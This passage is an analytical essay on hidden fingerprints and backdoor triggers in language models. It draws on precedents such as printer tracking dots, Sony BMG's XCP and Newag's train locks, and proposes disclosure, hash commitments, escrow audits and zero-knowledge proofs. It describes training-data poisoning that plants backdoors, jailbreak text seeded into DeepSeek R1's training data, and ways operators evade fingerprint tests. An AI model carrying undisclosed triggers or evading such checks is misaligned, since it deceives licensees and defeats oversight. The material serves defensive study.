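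The difference from printer dots is smaller for a fingerprint that marks every answer about health, because users then take away marked text, as printer users took away marked paper. The pattern still identifies only the model. It would be equivalent to the dots if an operator gave each user a separate pattern, because somebody could then trace an anonymous text to its author's account.

Publicity also does less damage to printer dots than to model fingerprints. The dots still worked after the EFF explained how to read them, because printers kept adding them and most people never tried to remove them. But an operator who learns a fingerprint's trigger can block it within minutes.

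### Sony BMG's copy protection

In 2005, the record company Sony BMG sold music CDs that installed copy-protection software when a customer played them on a Windows computer. One of the programs, XCP, was on about 50 titles and limited how many copies the customer could make. It also hid itself by making Windows conceal every file and running program whose name began with "$sys$".

Mark Russinovich, who nearly two decades later co-wrote the Chain & Hash paper, found XCP on his own computer while testing a tool that detects hidden software. He published his analysis on 31 October 2005. He had checked the licence agreement and found no mention of software he couldn't uninstall. When he removed the hidden files by hand, his CD drive stopped working.

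Within two weeks, criminals were distributing malicious programs with names that began with "$sys$", so that XCP would hide them from antivirus software. Sony BMG's first tool for removing XCP opened another security hole. By mid-November, the company was recalling the discs.

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, announced a settlement with Sony BMG in January 2007. The company had to state on the packaging if a disc limited copying or worked only on certain devices, get customers' consent before installing software, and give them a workable way to remove it. It also had to exchange discs and pay up to $150 to people whose computers were damaged by attempts to remove the software. The order barred Sony BMG from hiding such software from customers in future, but didn't forbid copy protection itself.

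The licence agreement is the part of the Sony BMG case most relevant to fingerprints. Sony BMG did disclose there that the disc would install a small program. A notice that a model "may contain protective features" would be about as informative.

Two of the FTC's requirements don't suit fingerprints, because a fingerprint that the licensee can easily find or remove is useless. Copy protection can still discourage casual copying after the customer knows about it. The requirements made sense for Sony BMG because its software went onto customers' computers, changed how they worked and weakened their security. A fingerprint stays inside the model's weights. A licensee who runs the weights on its own hardware does have something hidden on its computers, but the fingerprint can't conceal a virus, and deleting the model deletes it.

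Russinovich's two roles are consistent, then, because he objected to hidden code that took control of his computer and later proposed hidden replies that don't interfere with the user's computer. But customers of a fingerprinted model still need someone like him to check that the hidden behaviour is limited to those replies.

### Business software that stops working

Some business software vendors have included code that disables the program on a certain date or at the vendor's command, usually to pressure customers who don't pay. American courts have judged this differently depending on what the customer knew.

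In *American Computer Trust Leasing v. Jack Farrell Implement Co.* (1991), a vendor remotely switched off the software of farm machinery dealers who had stopped paying for it. The contract allowed this if a customer defaulted, and the vendor had warned the dealers. A federal court in Minnesota held that the vendor had merely exercised its rights under the contract, and an appeals court agreed.

In *Werner, Zaroff, Slotnick, Stern & Askenazy v. Lewis* (1992), a New York law firm sued a programmer it had hired to write its billing software. He had secretly added a condition that stopped the program when it reached a particular bill number, and the firm had to pay somebody else to get it working again. The court awarded the firm its losses, plus punitive damages because he had sabotaged the program deliberately.

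A hidden time limit can also lead to a claim under computer crime law. In *North Texas Preventative Imaging v. Eisenberg* (1996), a vendor in dispute with a medical imaging centre sent it an update disk containing code that would disable the system. The centre installed the update willingly, but hadn't agreed to the hidden code. A federal court in California allowed the centre to pursue a claim under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking.

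Some people objected to remote shutdown even when the customer had consented. Around 2000, a model state law on software contracts, the Uniform Computer Information Transactions Act, allowed it only if the customer had separately agreed to it and received 15 days' notice. Even then, a vendor couldn't shut the software down if it had reason to know that doing so would seriously harm public health or safety. Critics thought this was still too generous, and in 2002 the drafters changed the act to ban remote shutdown altogether. Only Virginia and Maryland adopted the act, so it had little direct effect, but it shows that even people sympathetic to vendors saw limits to what a contract should allow.

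These cases are a good guide to triggers that disable a model, but a poor one to ordinary fingerprints, because the losses differ. The law firm could show that its program had stopped working and what the repair cost. A licensee that discovers an undisclosed fingerprint has usually lost only the chance to object, which is hard to value in money.

Even for a disabling trigger, the comparison holds only between a developer and its own licensees. The hospital in the earlier example had unknowingly bought a service that ran on a stolen model, so the developer could not have warned it through a licence. The proposed rule about public health would have protected the hospital even before the outright ban.

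### Newag's locked trains

The most recent case began when Koleje Dolnośląskie, a rail operator in south-west Poland, hired the independent firm SPS to service trains built by the manufacturer Newag. In 2022, serviced trains failed to start, although their systems showed no fault. Notes from Poland's *Polish manufacturer accused of programming failures into its trains* (2023) reports that the operator charged SPS penalties of 2 million zloty (€462,000), decided that the firm lacked the necessary skills, and sent the trains back to Newag. Newag charged an additional fee and found that the trains worked. According to RailTarget, Newag attributed the stoppages to a "safety system" that didn't appear in 20,000 pages of documentation.

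SPS then hired Dragon Sector, a group of Polish security experts. Gizmodo's *How a Group of Train Hackers Exposed a Right to Repair* describes how they compared the software in working trains with that in locked ones. They reported several conditions that would lock a train. The fullest account is iFixit's *Polish Train Maker Is Suing the Hackers Who Exposed Its Anti-Repair Tricks*, although iFixit campaigns for independent repair and openly takes the hackers' side.

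The first version apparently locked any train that had stood still for ten days, as a train does during a long service. Two trains still waiting for a place at SPS also locked, which undermined Newag's explanation that SPS had damaged the others. After Newag repaired those two, the hackers found that the limit had increased to 21 days and that the software now also checked whether the train was near a known workshop. This check went wrong on one batch of trains, which shut down as they passed through Mińsk Mazowiecki station with passengers on board. One of the hackers told iFixit that Newag used to charge about €25,000 to unlock a train. Rolling Stock World's *Litigation over IT scandal involving Newag trains begins* reports the group's claim that another lock took effect after a million kilometres.

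Dragon Sector went public in December 2023, after about a year in which the authorities seemed to make little progress. Newag denied that it had installed any locks and suggested that hackers had added them. 404 Media's *Polish Hackers Repaired Trains the Manufacturer Artificially Bricked* reported that Newag also demanded that operators withdraw the trains Dragon Sector had repaired. In a January 2025 statement, Newag (2025) still denied responsibility for "anomalies" it attributed to unauthorised interference with the trains' control systems.

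In February 2024, Poland's acting national prosecutor, Bilewicz (2024), told parliament that prosecutors in Kraków were investigating whether somebody had misled the users of several dozen Newag trains and caused them financial loss. The competition authority also opened an investigation. The Central Anti-Corruption Bureau's *Inspection of the contract for the supply of electric multiple units* describes an audit, begun in March 2024, of a regional government's contract for 17 trains. The audit covers technical solutions that Newag may have used. Radio Kraków's *Afera wokół firmy Newag nie cichnie* reports that the rail regulator considered servicing terms a matter for the purchase contract and said that it wasn't the competent body. None of these steps is a finding against Newag.

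Newag sued SPS and three members of Dragon Sector in Warsaw for 6.45 million zloty, alleging copyright infringement and unfair competition, and brought a second suit in Gdańsk for 5.1 million zloty. The copyright case opened on 28 August 2024. According to Woźniak in *Newag admits*, the company conceded in that case that the hackers had not modified the trains' software.

The concession is part of a legal argument. European law lets the lawful user of a program decompile it (turn it back into readable code) to correct errors. Newag argues that if the hackers modified nothing, they corrected nothing, so the exception doesn't protect them. But Newag has also accused them of endangering passengers by modifying the software. Both claims can't be true of the same trains, though lawyers often make alternative arguments. The concession also makes it harder to claim that the hackers planted the locks.

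The accusation and the lawsuits don't seem to have hurt Newag's business much. In accounts dated 24 April 2026, Newag (2026) reported a significant rise in revenue for 2025. In January 2026, the Małopolska region ordered seven more trains for 311 million zloty, including maintenance by Newag. The accounts' note on court cases covers only land disputes, so it doesn't show whether the lawsuits have ended.

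If the hackers are right, the locks were aimed at paying customers who wanted to use a competitor's workshop, and they stranded passengers who had no part in the dispute. An ownership fingerprint doesn't target such customers or cut off service to bystanders. Dragon Sector could read the train's program and find the instruction that compared its position with a list of workshops. Inspectors of a model can't do the same, because its weights contain no such readable instruction.

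The incident at the Mińsk Mazowiecki station is nevertheless a useful warning to AI developers. The software treated a train's location as a sign that a competitor was repairing it, when no competitor was. A trigger meant to disable stolen models could similarly shut down an honest licensee's model.

Newag could have helped settle the dispute over who wrote the locks by depositing a dated hash of each software version it delivered. Anyone could then have checked whether a locked train was still running the original code. Similarly, a developer that deposits a dated hash of its released weights could later show whether somebody else had added a trigger.

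### Which differences mattered

| Case | Effect on an honest customer | Notice to the customer | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Map and directory traps | A few false entries | Usually none | Publishers used them in court without penalty |
| Printer dots | Every page traceable to a printer | None | Criticism, but no ban |
| Sony BMG | Hidden software and weaker security | A vague licence agreement | A recall and an FTC order |
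| Disabling code | Software stops working | Varied | Courts upheld it with notice and awarded damages without it |
| Newag | Trains stop, according to the hackers | None in the documentation | Investigations, and lawsuits by Newag |

Authorities were much more willing to act when hidden code affected the customer than when it only identified a copy. By that standard, a fingerprint that gives a short fixed reply is like the map traps, while a trigger that disables the model is like the Newag locks. This distinction is consistent with the earlier criterion that a response should be harmless and bounded.

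The printer dots show that a mark can do harm even if it only identifies. A trap street exposes a publisher who copied a map, but the dots can expose anyone who printed a page, including a source who trusted a journalist. A developer who wants to rely on the example of maps therefore has to make sure that the fingerprint identifies copies of the model and not the people who use it.

Notice mattered most when the hidden code could cause a loss. The farm machinery dealers could have refused the contract or paid their bills, whereas the law firm couldn't prepare for a shutdown it didn't know about. Map readers weren't warned either, but few people thought they should have been, because they had so little to lose. The precedents therefore don't show that every secret needs a warning, or that giving one is always enough.

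These cases are weaker evidence about the secrets people tolerated than about those they condemned. The FTC and the New York court gave reasons for acting against hidden code, but no authority explained why trap streets or tracking dots were acceptable. Map readers may not have known about the traps, and printer owners who disliked the dots had few other printers to choose from. A trap street does little harm, which is still a good reason to tolerate it, but a similar trap in a language model may do more. A driver misled by a false address loses a little time once, whereas a popular model could give the same false answer to thousands of people and to programs that act on it without checking.

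## What can a developer disclose without giving the trigger away?

A developer can disclose almost everything about a fingerprint except the trigger and the exact reply. It can announce how many fingerprints a model contains and what they do, and show later that it hasn't changed its list of fingerprints. It can also let an outsider check every entry, but it can't prove that the list is complete.

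A hypothetical developer licenses the weights of an eight-billion-parameter model to 50 companies. It has trained about 1,000 fingerprints into the model, the same ones in every copy, and publishes this statement with the release: "This model contains no more than 1,024 fingerprints. Each makes the model answer one particular question with at most five ordinary words. None makes it use a tool, write code, refuse a request or recommend a product." Four other measures support the statement.

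| Part | What it proves, and to whom | Cost in secrecy | How a dishonest developer could defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public statement | Nothing by itself, but anyone can hold the developer to it | Thieves learn the maximum number and the type of reply | Lie |
| Dated commitment | To anyone, that the list hasn't changed | Almost none | Commit to an incomplete list |
| List in escrow with an auditor | To the auditor, that the listed triggers do what the statement promises | One more place from which the list could leak | Leave a trigger off |
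| Records of the fingerprinting step | To the auditor, that this step added only the listed triggers | The auditor sees an unmarked copy of the model | Plant a trigger in another step |
| Rules for opening and replacing | To licensees, that the developer can't decide alone when to open the list | Every opened entry is used up | Slip in new triggers with the replacements |

### A statement that could turn out to be false

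The statement is useful because it's specific enough to be disproved. If a researcher finds a trigger that makes the model write insecure code, and can show that the developer planted it, the statement was false and licensees can act on that. A notice that the model "may contain protective features" is too vague to be disproved.

The details help a thief only a little. Careful thieves expect fingerprints anyway, but if they know the type of reply, they can look for short answers. If they knew the exact number of fingerprints, they would know when they had found them all, so the developer is better off announcing a maximum. It could also disclose how often users trigger the fingerprints by accident, because licensees who build software on the model need to know this and it is of little use to thieves.

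### A list that opens one entry at a time

A single hash of the whole list would show that the developer hadn't changed it, but to prove that one trigger was on the list, the developer would have to reveal all of them. It can avoid this by publishing a separate hash for each entry:

$$c_i = \text{Hash}(x_i \,\|\, y_i \,\|\, s_i)$$

Here $x_i$ is the trigger, $y_i$ is the reply, and $s_i$ is a long random number. Without the random number, anyone could guess that the list includes the question about Germany and the answer "Deutsch", hash that pair, and look for the result among the published hashes. To open entry 17, the developer reveals its trigger, reply and random number, and the other 1,023 entries stay hidden.

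The 1,024 hashes take up only 32 kilobytes. Each entry has its own hash, so anyone can see that the list has at most 1,024 entries, but the developer can include blanks to hide the exact number. The developer should publish a hash of the model's weights on the same day to tie the list to one particular file.

If somebody finds a hidden trigger, the developer can show that it was on the list by opening the matching entry. A fingerprinted model may also react to unlisted questions that resemble a trigger. The auditor could accept such a question if it is similar to the listed one and the model's reply is on the list. A dishonest developer might use this rule to excuse an unlisted trigger, but only one that produces a listed reply.

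### What the auditor checks

The auditor receives the full list, recomputes the hashes, and confirms that it has the same model file as the licensees. It then asks the model all the questions and compares the replies with the public statement. It should also try each trigger while the model is connected to tools. If the developer offered the model only as an online service, customers would have no file to compare, and the auditor would need access to the developer's servers to confirm which model was running.

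The auditor doesn't have to keep a readable copy of the list after the tests. A standard cryptographic method called secret sharing can split the list into three pieces, so that any two reconstruct it and one alone reveals nothing. If three organisations each held a piece, a dishonest employee at one of them couldn't sell the list, and the list would survive if one organisation closed.

Licensees who don't trust the auditor could ask the developer to open 50 entries chosen by a public lottery held after the date of the commitment. If 5% of the entries broke the promise in the statement, the lottery would miss all of them only about 7% of the time, but it would miss a single bad entry 95% of the time. It can detect widespread cheating but can't replace an auditor who reads the whole list, and it uses up the 50 fingerprints it reveals.

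### Repeating the fingerprinting step

For stronger evidence, the developer can keep the weights from just before and just after the fingerprinting, along with the full training data and settings for that step. The auditor can then repeat the step and check whether it produces the later weights. This is practical because fingerprinting takes very little computing compared with the rest of training. The result may not match exactly, because processors working in parallel can round numbers slightly differently each time. The auditor therefore has to allow for small differences, and a dishonest developer might try to hide a change among them.

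Banerjee and Aarne recommend similar records for AI development in general, including logs that nobody can secretly alter and an account of what data went into a model and where it came from. They consider these methods "significantly underdeveloped".

A careful developer would let the auditor examine the earlier weights only on the developer's own computers. Those weights are an unmarked copy of the same model, which is what a thief would want. Someone with both versions could also compare their answers to the same questions, which might expose some of the triggers.

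### The trigger that isn't on the list

All of these checks start from the list, so they can't find a trigger that the developer left off it. The auditor can't find one by trial and error either. For example, one version of Chain & Hash uses triggers of ten random tokens, which allows roughly $10^{51}$ possible triggers with a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens.

The records reveal an omission only if the developer planted the trigger during the recorded step. A dishonest developer could plant it earlier, during the main training. Banerjee and Aarne cite research by Anthropic in which 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Even if the developer recorded the entire training process, the auditor would have to find a few hundred documents among many millions.

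An honest developer can leave a trigger off the list too. Banerjee and Aarne report that in 2025 a security researcher known as "Pliny the Liberator" placed text in public code repositories, which later became training data for the Chinese model DeepSeek R1. The model learned from the text how to get around its own safety rules. If DeepSeek had listed every trigger it planted, the list would still have been incomplete. A developer can honestly promise only that the list contains every trigger it knows about.

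A bounty could make it riskier for the developer to deliberately leave a planted trigger off the list. The developer could deposit a large sum with the auditor, payable to anyone who finds an unlisted one. The finder would have to show the trigger working on the original file, so that nobody could train one into their own copy and claim the reward. But people can often find strange inputs that make an ordinary model misbehave, even though nobody planted them. If an input had the same effect on the weights from before the fingerprinting, the auditor would know that the fingerprinting step hadn't caused it, but not whether somebody had planted the trigger earlier.

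### When to open the list, and how to replace used triggers

The developer and its licensees should agree in advance on who can ask the auditor to open the list. A court or arbitrator could open the entries that the developer relied on in an ownership dispute. If a researcher found a suspicious trigger, the auditor could confirm whether it was listed. A thief might use this service to test guesses at triggers, so the auditor should answer only about triggers that the person has already shown to work, since a thief would learn little more from those answers.

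*Training AI to be Loyal* (Oh, Tyagi and Viswanath, 2025) assumes that each trigger works only once. The developer can't add new triggers to copies that licensees already have, so replacements must wait for the next version of the model. That version needs its own commitment, audit and records. Otherwise, a dishonest developer could pass an audit with the first version and add a harmful trigger to the second.

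Oh and colleagues also suggest a fingerprint that the developer can reuse. The developer secretly labels some words "red" and others "green", and trains the model to give one reply if a question contains more red words than green ones and another reply if it doesn't. The developer can then write any number of new questions from the same word lists. They report that in a test the fingerprint could be reused without the operator removing it, but they give no figures. In an escrow arrangement, the developer would have to deposit the word lists and the rule, because a few sample questions wouldn't show the auditor everything that could trigger the reply.

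### What zero-knowledge proofs can add

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone prove a statement without revealing the secret behind it. For this release, the developer could publish a large set $R$ of harmless replies and prove, for each hidden entry, that

$$c_i = \text{Hash}(x_i \,\|\, y_i \,\|\, s_i), \qquad M(x_i) = y_i, \qquad y_i \in R$$

The proof would show that the entry matches its published hash, that the model $M$ gives the listed reply, and that the reply is in the harmless set. Anyone could check it without seeing the trigger or trusting the auditor. The set would have to contain thousands of common words so that an operator couldn't block them all.

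Such proofs are feasible for medium-sized models. The 2024 paper "zkLLM: Zero Knowledge Proofs for Large Language Models" reports a system that can prove a 13-billion-parameter model's computation in under 15 minutes without revealing the weights, using a proof smaller than 200 kilobytes. At 15 minutes each, proving 1,024 triggers would take about 11 days on one machine. If the time grows in proportion to the model's size, each trigger would take nearly eight hours for a 400-billion-parameter model, though a developer could still prove a sample of them.

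Proving how a model was trained is much harder. Another system from 2024, Kaizen, took about 15 minutes to prove a single training step for an image classifier with ten million parameters. At the same rate per parameter, one step for the imagined eight-billion-parameter model would take more than eight days, and fingerprinting takes many steps. For a model this large, it's more practical for the auditor to repeat the step.

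Even a very fast system wouldn't solve the problem of the missing trigger, because the proof above covers only the entries on the list. A proof of training would show only that a particular starting model and dataset produced the released weights. Neither proof would rule out a backdoor in the starting model.

Secure hardware needs fewer resources than cryptographic methods. A trusted execution environment is a protected part of a processor that can sign a record of the program it ran. The developer could run the fingerprinting step inside one and give the auditor the signed record. *OML* (Cheng, Contente and colleagues, 2024) compares ways to control how people use a downloaded model, and rates the resource demands of secure hardware as moderate and those of cryptographic methods as high. With secure hardware, however, everyone has to trust the company that made the processor.

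### What Sentient discloses

Sentient, an organisation that develops open models and cryptocurrency-based ways to share ownership of them, announces its fingerprints. Several researchers behind *OML* and *Training AI to be Loyal* belong to it. The public description of its 70-billion-parameter model Dobby, *Dobby-Unhinged-Llama-3.3-70B*, has a section headed "Fingerprinting", where Sentient explains that a community owns the fingerprints and can use them to prove ownership and identify unauthorised use. Sentient also links to the code for the method.

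The description omits most of what the imagined developer discloses. It doesn't give the number of fingerprints or the type of reply, and it doesn't mention a dated commitment or an auditor. Its benchmark table compares the finished Dobby with the Llama model that Sentient started from. Dobby scores lower on following instructions (85.4% compared with 93.4%) and slightly higher on the other four benchmarks. Sentient also trained Dobby to have a blunt personality and firm opinions, so a reader can't tell whether the fingerprints contributed to the drop. Sentient could have shown whether they did, without revealing a trigger, by publishing scores from just before and just after the fingerprinting.

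Sentient is more open about Dobby's loyalty, which also sounds like a hidden feature. The description presents Dobby as loyal to personal freedom and cryptocurrency, "even when coerced to speak otherwise". In one example, a user asks how to gamble money for the highest return. The original Llama model declines, but Dobby suggests a mix of investments that includes cryptocurrency. This advice may suit an organisation with an interest in cryptocurrency, but anyone who reads the description knows about the bias. The loyalty is therefore overt, and people can criticise it as a bad idea but not for being secret.

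It's less clear who holds the secret list. Oh and colleagues write that the fingerprints have to stay secret until someone uses them, but also that the model's owners share them. According to a press release, Sentient attracted more than 650,000 people to a campaign that gave out digital tokens of ownership. If all of them received the whole list, an operator who wanted to avoid detection could get it by joining. The plan could work if each owner received a different fingerprint, but Oh and colleagues don't explain how Sentient divides the fingerprints.

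Under their plan for enforcing payment, a developer can disclose how the enforcement works and hide only the list of triggers. Operators sign a licence, deposit money, and request a signed permission for every question they answer with the model. Testers pose as customers and send secret triggers. If the model gives the secret reply and the operator has no permission for that question, the operator loses some of the deposit. Honest operators can use their permissions to disprove an accusation.

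If an operator hides a share $\alpha$ of its questions, Cheng and colleagues calculate that $n$ tests will catch it with a probability of

$$1-(1-\alpha)^n$$

For an operator that hides 1% of its questions, 300 tests give a 95% chance of detection. But this figure holds only if every fingerprint still works. Cheng and colleagues report that roughly half or more survive ordinary fine-tuning in a model with up to 2,000 fingerprints. If exactly half survived, the chance would fall to about 78%. It also depends on the operator being unable to recognise a test. An operator that requested permission for every odd-looking question and hid only ordinary ones could avoid detection for much longer.

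Other disclosures give less information. Mistral's chief executive mentioned a watermark only after the marked model had leaked. The published code for Chain & Hash doesn't show whether Microsoft uses the method in any product. Meta's licence for Llama 3.3, which also governs Dobby, has no clause about fingerprints, so a company reading it can't tell whether the model has none or Meta chose not to mention them.

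### Withholding a secret and denying it

AI companies have already had to decide what a model should do when a user asks about a secret. A business that builds a product on somebody else's model usually gives the model a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the user doesn't see. The business may want to keep these instructions from competitors.

Anthropic's constitution, which describes how the company's Claude models should behave, allows Claude to decline to share a system prompt. In the version published in January 2026, Claude may also decline to reveal which model a product is built on, but it shouldn't deny being Claude. A similar rule for fingerprints would let a developer refuse to name a trigger but not deny that any exist.

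OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025 version) takes a slightly different approach to the same problem. The model should refuse to reveal confidential instructions, and its refusal shouldn't confirm or deny what they contain, much like the "may contain" notice discussed earlier. Refusing to confirm a detail is different from lying about it, which the document prohibits in a separate rule.

OpenAI has since revised the document, and the current version dates from 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a text organised around five values, including honesty and transparency. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compared this text with an earlier version and found them similar in philosophy and in practice, so the approach to confidential instructions has probably not changed much.

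In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI also promises never to use system messages to compromise the model's objectivity in its own products. This promise bears on the self-favouring advice in the earlier comparison of hidden mechanisms. Mowshowitz reports that the Model Spec's strictest principles, which include this kind of promise, stayed the same in October. But the promise doesn't cover behaviour that a developer trains into the weights, such as a fingerprint or a backdoor that favours the developer's products. A developer could close this gap by extending the promise to anything it adds in training.

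These rules also assume that the model has access to the secret. This is true of a system prompt, which is included in every conversation, but a fingerprinted model may be unable to report its own triggers and could mistakenly tell a user that it has none. The developer can prevent this by training the model to mention the public statement when someone asks about triggers. The developer should also choose fingerprint replies that are true. "Deutsch" is an accurate answer to a question about Germany, but a fingerprint made of invented facts about a novel requires the model to give users false information.

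### What the law requires

Neither the European Union nor the United States has a specific rule about hidden fingerprints in models. The EU's AI Act comes closest to requiring disclosure. Since August 2025, it has required developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation and give it to regulators on request. The documentation must cover the model's design, the training process and methods, the main design choices, and the type and origin of the training data. Fingerprinting is a form of training, so a developer would be wise to describe it there, but the description would make sense without the triggers.

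Businesses that build products on the model are entitled to separate documents that give them a good understanding of what it can and can't do, but the developer may protect its trade secrets. A statement like the imagined developer's would fit this rule well, because the business would learn how the fingerprints could affect its product without learning the triggers.

Developers of free and open-source models don't have to prepare either set of documents unless the model is powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk. But under guidelines that the European Commission published in 2025, a licence that allows only research or non-commercial use doesn't qualify as free and open-source. Many developers who fingerprint a published model want to enforce such a restriction, so they would still have to prepare the documents.

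Article 78 of the Act requires regulators to protect trade secrets, ask only for information they strictly need, keep it secure, and delete it when they no longer need it. A developer could therefore argue that a regulator should inspect the hashes and the auditor's report before asking for the full list of triggers. A regulator that suspected a harmful backdoor would have a much better reason to see the triggers.

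In the US, the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 protects information only if its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret and it is valuable because others don't know it. A developer can give an auditor the list of triggers and still meet these conditions if the auditor signs a confidentiality agreement. Sending a trigger to a suspected thief's service is riskier, because the operator hasn't agreed to keep it secret and can read it in the service's records. The developer will probably lose protection for that trigger, but not for the others.

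The Act also permits reverse engineering, which means working out a secret by studying a lawfully obtained product. A licensee who discovers a trigger this way hasn't stolen it. The developer can forbid reverse engineering in the licence, but must then rely on contract law.

The same two conditions apply to the model itself. A company can call its weights a trade secret if it keeps them on guarded servers, and a fingerprint can help show that somebody took them. If it publishes the weights, it has to rely on its licence or on copyright instead. Neither may help much against distillation. *Stealing the mind of a machine* (Karim, 2026) discusses Anthropic's accusation that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax extracted Claude's abilities by sending it millions of questions. Copyright protects human expression, and courts and copyright offices have generally refused to treat a machine's output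 as human-authored. Karim concludes that training on such output doesn't infringe copyright under traditional doctrine. A fingerprint that survived distillation could therefore prove where a rival's training data came from without proving that the rival broke copyright law.

A California law in force since January 2026 requires large AI developers to publish safety documents but lets them black out trade secrets. A developer that does this must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing the secret, and keep the full version for five years. The imagined release is similar, in that the public would know a secret exists and the developer would keep a copy for later inspection.

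The other rule helps expose triggers left off the list, which an auditor would have almost no chance of finding by searching the model. The Defend Trade Secrets Act protects people who reveal a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected violation of the law. An engineer who knew that a company had left a harmful trigger off its list could report it to a regulator without being liable for disclosing a trade secret.
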